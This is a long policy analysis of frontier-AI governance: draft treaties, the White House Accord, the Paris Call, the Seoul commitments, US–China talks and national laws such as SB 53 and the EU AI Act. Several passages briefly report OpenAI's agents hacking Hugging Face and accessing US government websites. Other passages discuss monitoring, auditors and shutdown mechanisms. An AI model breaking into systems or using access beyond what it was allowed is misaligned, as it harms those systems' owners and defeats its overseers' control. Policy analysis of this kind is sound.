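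Of the weaknesses Scher and colleagues admit in their draft, its treatment of existing models has aged worst. The draft mostly leaves people free to run them, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research by much. Once a model can do that, Scher and colleagues say, the rules have to cover running it as well as training it, which would require far more intrusive monitoring. Anthropic already proposes to track how much of its research AI does, and SB 27 would make developers wait before using a new model for that work. Governments that took up the draft now would probably have to rewrite this part first.

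Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone to sign the whole text at once. They also offer a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building, as arms control often has.

### What other texts ask for

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. Its framework convention requires governments to ensure that public authorities' use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's rules or achieve the same aims through other measures. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and leaves out most research and development before release. Each party must consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium, but decides for itself whether to impose one.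 The convention doesn't limit compute or provide for international inspectors.

The US, under President Biden, signed this convention along with Britain and the EU, but China took no part in the negotiations. Most of the convention's duties would not apply to a company that trained a dangerous model for internal use. The convention is useful for governing AGI mainly because its parties meet regularly and can consider additions. They could in principle negotiate a protocol on frontier models, although a human-rights body without Chinese participation would be poorly suited to setting limits on training.

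The Global Call for AI Red Lines had no legal force. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. Its examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting AI systems copy themselves without human approval. The public can understand such lines much more easily than a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. But the call left governments to choose the lines, which made it easier to sign but postponed the difficult decision, and someone would still have to test whether a model was close to crossing one. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on such a list.

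A year after the Red Lines call, on 21 September 2026, political leaders issued a text of their own, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make expertise and trusted evaluation available to countries in every region.
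3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries are Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The US, China, Britain, France and Russia, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, were not among the original signatories. Other leaders can still sign.

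This coalition is broader than a purely European one, and it has at least some control over the chip supply because it includes the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Companies can't make testing mandatory, so the first request amounts to a call for laws that the signatories would have to pass themselves. The third comes closest to what Scher and colleagues want, but it is only a request for states to "explore" an institution, and it doesn't name a threshold. The second is the easiest to act on, since the signatories could start sharing incident reports among themselves without waiting for the United States or China.

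### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China had meanwhile agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks served US security because they offered insight into China's advances and weak points. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

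Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the US, the two governments made the talks regular. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's description of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents.

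Each government published its own account of the visit. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue" as the seventh of its eight items. The difference in name hardly matters, but the dialogue rests on two separate announcements, neither of which limits what anyone may build. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that by 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying the dialogue had begun.

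Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His two descriptions of the agreement differ in scope. He first said that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, which would include a drone choosing its target. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would not cover the drone's choice.

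*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Human involvement could mean as little as an officer spending two seconds approving a machine's list of targets. Outsiders would also struggle to find out afterwards whether a person or a program had made the decision. Still, the understanding goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also the closest the two countries have come to the kind of red line proposed in the 2025 call.

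The US and China nevertheless continued to compete over AI. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The next chance to add anything will be in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why the US rejects international governance

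On the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Revell (2026) reported in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* that Trump had said much the same to the UN in September.

His main worry is that international rules would hold the US back against China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). This is a good reason to refuse an agreement that binds the US alone, but not one that binds both countries and lets each check on the other, because each would be giving up the race in return for the other doing so. China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and it is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organisation. But a government can support oversight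 in a speech and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The US could test China's sincerity by proposing such inspections, and would learn more that way than by refusing to discuss them.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has a different reason for opposing new international structures. He told the Security Council that the US was already taking steps to develop AI safely, that nothing justified a pause, and that countries should make their own rules, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. National rules do have real advantages, since a legislature can pass them without foreign consent and a court can enforce them. But they leave each country exposed to other countries' mistakes. If a company in San Francisco tests an AI system carelessly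 and loses control of it, the system can attack computers in Norway. However good Norway's own rules are, its government may have no authority over the company.

The State Department makes an economic case. In June 2026 Under Secretary Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and favoured "innovation sovereignty", meaning good conditions for entrepreneurs, researchers and investors. His speech, covered in IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), introduced a declaration at a US-led summit. So the US is willing to make international agreements about AI if they promote the technology rather than restrict it. Helberg's argument is strong against a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which they concede would be costly. It is much weaker against sharing accident reports, which costs little and could prevent the kind of disaster that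 turns the public against AI.

Stan reports that Kratsios has also warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Framework conventions do work this way, and their supporters want them to. Governments accept something vague, keep meeting, and add firmer duties as they go. But each protocol needs fresh consent, so a country can join the convention and stay out of what follows, as the US did with Kyoto.

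Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's position contrasts even with Xi's. That may be true, but isolation puts little pressure on a country that is home to most of the leading laboratories. American voters, companies or a serious accident seem more likely to change the policy than more foreign governments signing an agreement.

### Whether two countries are enough

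Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both agreed to pause, they estimate that it would take perhaps a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

The cost of training would not stop the others for long. At $2 an hour for each chip, the price assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same result would cost about $15 million two years later, which most governments and many companies could afford. Progress would probably slow once the two countries with the most AI researchers stopped looking for better algorithms, so the pause might last somewhat longer than this calculation implies.

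Chips are a better barrier because few places can make them. ASML's chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, most advanced logic chips come from Taiwan, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. If those three governments cooperated, the US and China could cut off nearly everyone else. To be effective, a two-country agreement would therefore need the cooperation of about five governments in total, which is still far fewer than 193. However, an embargo would work slowly because it wouldn't affect chips that other countries already own. AI chips usually last a few years, so the shortage might become serious only as the two-year lead was running out.

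Open-weight models weaken the embargo further, since a developer in a third country could take the best published model and continue training it. Additional training of 10^23 FLOP, the most that the draft treaty would allow on an existing model, costs only about $140,000. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement that included China would stop many new releases, but it could not recall models already published. Developers outside the agreement would start from the best model published before the signing, and each new release before then gives them a better starting point.

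How much already published models weaken an agreement depends on what the agreement is for. If it is meant to keep hacking tools away from criminals, it would come too late for any skill that a published model already has. An agreement meant to prevent superintelligence could still work if the best published model, even with all the training that outsiders could add, fell well short of superintelligence. Nobody knows whether that is true today, and it becomes less likely with every release.

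The US and China could therefore begin a pause by themselves, but they could not sustain it for long without help. The Netherlands and South Korea would give up chip sales to enforce rules they had no part in writing. They could reasonably ask for seats on the Executive Council in return, and the draft would let the US and China offer those seats.

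## Bringing companies and civil society into an agreement

The Trump administration rejects international governance of AI, but it has made an agreement with companies that build it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six weeks later, France secured support from another group of governments, companies and researchers for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from its 2018 call on cyberspace. Companies had already made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. All three consist of voluntary commitments, which no court or regulator can enforce as such.

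### Why governments sign with companies

Companies have information that governments need. For example, an official drafting a rule on how closely engineers must monitor training runs would have to ask the people who conduct them. Companies also decide who gets access to an unreleased model, so a government that wants to test one, as Britain does, has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

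Voluntary agreements are also faster than legislation. The Accord's terms fit on one page, and the companies accepted deadlines for them about nine weeks after signing. The EU's AI Act took more than three years just to enter into force. A company can apply a promise in every country where it works, without waiting for each legislature to act.

When governments rely on voluntary commitments, they give up most of their power to enforce the terms, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise has usually broken no law. Some commitments can be enforced indirectly. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives its customers, and investors can sue over misleading statements, but these cases require proof that the company misled people, which is different from proof that it was unsafe. Laws such as SB 53 can also hold a large developer to its own published safety framework.

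Governments also lose some independence. Companies that help write the terms will prefer duties they already meet, and a president who has celebrated a deal will be slow to admit it is failing. The deal may also take the place of a law. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Civil-society groups, such as charities and research institutes, can bring expertise without a commercial stake and speak for people who neither build AI nor govern it. But if they put their names to a weak agreement, they risk making it look more independent than it is and then finding it awkward to criticise.

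### The three texts

| | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 21 May 2024 | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Signatories | 16 companies, later 20 | President Trump and six American companies | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch government's list |
| Notable absentees | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Microsoft, Amazon, all foreign companies | The US, China, Google, Meta |
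| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and set risk limits | Set up four layers of control | Build common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms and early warning |
| Deadlines | February 2025 | None at first; December 2026 and January 2027 added later | None |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | An auditor hired by each company | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

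Official copies of the Paris Call list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also names ten companies and four civil-society organisations, including LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI and all four civil-society organisations.

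The copies also differ in wording. The Dutch copy and the French presidency's own, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not. A treaty normally has a depositary, an office that keeps the authoritative text and the list of parties. The Paris Call would benefit from having one too, since it remains open to new signatories.

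OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed all three texts. Microsoft signed in Seoul and Paris but not in Washington, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch where the Accord's six signatories signed it. Google and Meta signed in Seoul and Washington but not in Paris. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions but didn't sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

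The absence of Chinese companies may matter more. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments, but no Chinese company is listed for either 2026 text, so both lack a leading developer of open-weight models.

### What the companies promised

The Seoul commitments contain the strictest promise in the three texts. Each company agreed to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets the level itself and can later change it.

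The Accord has no such promise to stop. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
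3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Listed companies have their accounts checked in much the same way, but the law requires the auditor's opinion to be public and allows a regulator to punish an auditor who does the job badly. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors. The Accord has no equivalent, and a laboratory unhappy with its safety auditor could presumably hire another.

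The Accord also keeps the findings inside the company. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority receives the reports. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that the committee receiving them is each company's board of directors. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee the company.

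OpenAI's recent history suggests which layers matter most. Months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, employees warned management that it was not adequately monitoring new models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation that Görgen summarises. Managers told them that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The employees saw the problem but couldn't make anyone act. In other cases OpenAI didn't notice the problem. Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. An outside auditor would help with both failures, but only if it had good access to the systems and someone to tell if the board did nothing.

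The Paris Call is broader and more vaguely worded. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a shared repository. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control, including during training and internal use".

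That last clause is useful because it covers models a company keeps in-house, though it doesn't work for downloaded copies of an open-weight model. It also requires a developer to have an off switch without specifying when anyone must use it.

Other clauses are easier to evade. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never allowed outside evaluation could argue that refusing it is an existing practice. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment adds little if those standards are already law, and it requires nothing if no standards exist.

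Unlike the Accord, the Paris Call gives governments duties. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, recognise the need for clear laws on who is liable for large-scale damage, and join the companies in committing to share warnings of serious incidents. The whistleblower channels could do more good than some of the promises to evaluate models, since OpenAI's employees had the relevant information before anyone else.

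Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that helped launch the 2025 call for red lines, criticises the Paris Call for lacking means of enforcement. The Paris Call also sets no shared limits on risk, which makes it weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments, which at least required companies to choose their own limits. Published evaluations in a common format would still be useful, because they would let outsiders compare companies and make shared limits easier to write later.

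### Deadlines without penalties

The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), and met the six companies on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the meeting set dates for four central goals of the Accord. Elon Musk had signed for xAI, but when the companies were listed by the December meeting, the list named SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February.

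By 31 December, each company must have an internal team monitoring the safety of its models and must have hired an outside auditor. The dates for minimum control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The companies should also publish a roadmap for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, according to *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

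The order of these dates is slightly odd because the auditors arrive in December, but the minimum standards they would use to judge a company may not exist until the end of January. Hiring early makes sense because an auditor needs time to learn how a laboratory works. But an auditor who has already signed a contract may find it harder to object if the standards turn out to be weak.

The companies will have a large part in writing the standards, because they agreed in the Accord to meet regularly and establish them. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a private body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. According to Görgen, it would define how companies report incidents, and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the laboratories would have to create it without the government. Nobody has explained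 how this body would fit with the Accord.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, promised "consequences" for companies that break it but didn't specify any. The task force could still embarrass a company in public. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence, so companies that want government contracts might try to avoid displeasing him. But this pressure depends on the administration's mood, and a company in favour with the White House might feel none of it.

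The signatories don't agree on what the Accord is for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow. Its weak enforcement would matter much less if Congress used the Accord as the first draft of a law, but Congress could instead treat it as a reason to do nothing, leaving the US with a promise in place of a possible law.

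### Whether companies keep such promises

The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check because the companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. By March, twelve of the twenty signatories had published policies, according to METR. One of the twelve, xAI, had published only a draft and later missed its own deadline for finishing it. The eight companies that had not published suffered no obvious consequence. The Paris summit's programme excluded any follow-up from the companies, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

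Twelve of the twenty companies published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, a mediocre result given that a small team could keep that promise in a few months. But no company had such a policy before 2023, and the published frameworks later gave California legislators something to build on. The Seoul commitments probably mattered more for making these frameworks normal than for binding companies.

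The promises that companies made to President Biden's White House provide a larger test. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, and nine more joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights, helping people to recognise AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight commitments to assess, from public evidence, whether each of the 16 companies kept them.

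The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere, so securing them was one of the more important promises.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so would score zero, and security teams have some reason to keep quiet. Yet a company can confirm that an outside firm has tested its defences without revealing how they work. If it discloses nothing, the public cannot tell whether it kept its promise.

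High scores for disclosure don't guarantee careful conduct either. OpenAI led this ranking in 2025, and a year later its agents were breaking into other organisations' systems. The study didn't measure how well companies contained their agents, so the break-ins don't make its findings wrong. But a government that used the ranking to decide which companies to trust could have trusted the wrong one.

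The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is broader. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the rest received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, meaning its plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's. Experts' grades involve more judgement than a checklist does, and a different panel might have graded more generously. But the results fit the other evidence, in which companies do best on promises to write and test things, and worst on promises that would require large sacrifices if they took them seriously.

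A commitment to stop development demands the most from a company. In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more capable models if its safety measures did not keep up. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and the world might be less safe.

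This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and Anthropic concluded that it should not promise to slow down while its rivals race ahead. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could just as easily have made it in 2023, when it made the promise and gained a reputation for caution partly as a result. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its limits. It is debatable whether the new policy is compatible with that promise, and the commitments don't give anyone the job of deciding.

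A conditional promise might last longer. Anthropic could promise to pause whenever OpenAI and Google DeepMind also paused, and the other two could make the same promise. None of them would have to fall behind alone, so none could use that as a reason to withdraw. But each would need a way to confirm that the others had paused, and none of the three texts provides one.

### What happened in other industries

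Companies, campaigners and governments have made similar arrangements for decades in industries such as forestry, clothing and palm oil. The Institute for Multi-Stakeholder Initiative Integrity reviewed 40 of them in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). It concluded that they had helped build trust and start conversations, but had not effectively held companies to account, protected people from abuses or got them compensation. Companies had too much influence over the rules, monitoring was weak, and the people the initiatives were meant to protect rarely had a say in running them. The institute warned governments not to treat such initiatives as a substitute for regulation.

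Outside audits can fail, as one did in the clothing industry. In August 2012 auditors certified the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi under a well-known international labour standard. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of whom couldn't get out. An auditor hired under the White House Accord could make a similar mistake if the company controls what the auditor sees, or if the visit is short and the standard easy to pass.

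The same industry produced a much stronger agreement. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed a legally binding contract on fire and building safety. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. The unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke the contract, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case. Companies can therefore be held to an agreement without a treaty or a new law, as long as they sign a contract with someone who has the right and the will to enforce it.

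AI is easier to monitor than clothing production in one way, because there are only a few frontier developers but thousands of clothing factories. But AI companies may be much more tempted to break an agreement, since a company that does so might hope to lead the most valuable industry, whereas a clothing brand that ignores fire safety saves only a little on each shirt.

### A test for new texts

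Four questions can help to judge whether a new promise is likely to change what a company does:

1. Could someone outside the company observe whether it had kept the promise?
2. Is there a date by which it must do so?
3. Will someone whom the company did not choose, and cannot dismiss, check?
4. Would breaking the promise cost the company more than keeping it?

The Seoul promise to publish a framework was observable and had a deadline, and anyone with an internet connection could check it, but breaking it had almost no consequences. The Accord's promise to hire an auditor also has a deadline, but outsiders can observe the hiring only if the company names the auditor, and the company chooses the auditor itself. The Paris Call's promise of a shutdown mechanism meets none of these four criteria.

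A promise can pass the test and still be trivial, so the harm it would prevent also matters, which is why the shutdown clause is worth strengthening. For example, each developer could agree to shut down its most capable internal model by 1 June in front of inspectors chosen by the signatory governments. The inspectors would publish how long the shutdown took, and a developer that refused or failed would lose a $100 million deposit.

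## Setting baseline rules in national and regional law

A legislature can impose duties on companies that have made no voluntary commitments. Laws and bills on frontier AI draw on six main duties, which from mildest to strictest are to publish a safety plan, assess risks, accept outside testing, obtain a licence, wait before taking a next step, and stop. The American laws passed so far mostly impose the milder duties. The EU requires more, and China already requires something close to a licence, though mainly to control what chatbots tell the public.

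### Six duties, from mildest to strictest

A safety plan explains how a developer will detect and limit severe risks. Writing one costs a large company very little, and employees, journalists and regulators can then compare it with what the company does. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that new laws increasingly use these plans to hold companies to account. But a company can publish a plan that commits it to almost nothing. Bullock (2026) gives the example of xAI in *Congress Should Do Something*. xAI complies with California's SB 53 by describing its practices in brief, general terms. If a company can be fined for breaking its plan, its lawyers will advise it to promise less.

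A duty to assess risks requires the developer to look for dangers before a set point, usually release, and record what it finds. The assessment takes staff, computing time and perhaps a few weeks. It tends to fail when an honest finding would cost the developer a lot of money, because the assessors work for the developer, which wants to release the model.

Outside testing reduces that conflict of interest, but the developer has to show valuable secrets to outsiders, and the testing fails if the testers have too little power or time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed American framework in which a federal body must test each model before release but can't block it. The developer may go ahead if the testers miss their deadline, so an understaffed body wouldn't hold up a release. Illinois has passed a law requiring private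 audits, but the companies pay the auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. The Institute suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

If the law requires only testing, a developer may usually proceed unless someone objects, but under licensing it must wait for an authority's approval. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day in sales, a 90-day review would cost its developer $900 million, and a small company might not survive the wait. Licensing authorities can also come to depend on the companies they license. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

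A waiting period lets a developer finish a model but delays its use in building the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. If the new model makes research s times as fast, the work done during a wait of w days would have taken only w/s days with the model, so the developer loses w(1 − 1/s) days. A 60-day wait delays the next model by 30 days if the new one doubles the speed of research, and by 54 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The delay is therefore longest when AI speeds up research most, which is when people worried about runaway self-improvement would want it to be.

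Developers could get around a badly drafted waiting period. Amodei's version would apply to models "with significantly greater capabilities", so a company could advance in many steps, each too small to count. SB 27, the California bill, avoids this problem by counting the wait from the developer's last change to the model's weights. According to Lifland and colleagues, the company could still train, evaluate and sell the model during the wait, and use it for safety work.

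An order to stop, whether temporary or permanent, is the easiest duty to state but the hardest to obey. It can end a company's main business and deprive everyone else of the model's benefits. Researchers may also move to a country without the rule. A pause also needs a condition for ending it, because without one it becomes a ban by default.

### The laws already passed

| Law | Main duties | Largest fine | Who enforces it | Status |
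|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data; if the model poses systemic risk, also evaluate it, reduce the risk, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
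| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, assess risks from internal use, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Similar duties on frameworks, model reports and incidents | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | New York's attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect in January 2027 |
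| China's interim measures on generative AI | Pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence opinion | Depends on other laws; regulators can also suspend the service | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | In force since August 2023 |

The EU's AI Act falls between requiring risk assessment and requiring outside testing. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Act states companies' duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, report to the AI Office on each model that poses systemic risk, and normally bring in outside evaluators. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show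 that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance by other means, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on published plans and risk assessments, and neither lets an official block a model. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's legislature passed a stricter version of RAISE in 2025 that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state's governor had the ban removed in negotiations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that across the states the strictest bills failed and the ones that became law mostly copied what companies already did.

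China's system comes closest to licensing, because the regulator can refuse to register a service. But the assessment mostly checks the service's output for political and other unlawful content. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory in Beijing could use a dangerous model internally without registering it.

The fines differ greatly in effect. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 would be about 26 minutes' revenue. In the racing game, a penalty that small would not change anyone's choice even if detection were certain, so SB 53 has to work mainly through publicity. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed federal fines based on a company's worldwide revenue that would rise with repeated violations, as Quartz (2026) reported.

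Regulators do not appear to have publicly fined anyone so far under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute was partly about an ambiguous passage in the framework. China's regulator has been much more active. In 2025 it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a single campaign, though again its main concern was content.

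The US government took its most forceful action against a frontier model under its export powers rather than any of these AI laws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. He calls this a de facto licensing regime with no due process for the company, and argues that Congress should replace such improvised measures with a proper law.

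### Liability

Liability applies after harm occurs, when injured people can sue the company. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. Nobody has to define AGI or foresee the accident, and a company that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to prevent them. In the EU, a revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product if a company puts it on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective system will not have to prove that the company was careless.

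But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion. Its incentive to prevent the disaster is one-hundredth of what it should be. Victims may also struggle to prove which company's model an attacker used.

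Amodei wants liability alongside regulation, and says obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees on both points. The Future of Life Institute would add criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. The threat of prison would deter executives even when the damage exceeded the company's assets, but it would also give them a strong reason to hide near misses.

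### Proposals for stricter rules

The main frontier-AI bill in the US Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department before developing or operating a frontier model. Registration would be much weaker than a licence, because a company would only have to file details about its owners and contacts and pay a fee. Most violations of these transparency rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

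The very largest developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the department and the company at the same time on whether the company was controlling its risks, including those from models it used only internally. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had warned of the problem and the company had ignored its advice. The Illinois auditors Bullock worries about are unlicensed. Fathom, which supports the bill, likes the competition between verifiers because they could improve their methods without waiting for Congress.

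The standard verifiers would apply is more worrying. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $500 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is only $100 billion. Most people would probably want a limit below 1% on the chance of a disaster that large, whatever the benefits.

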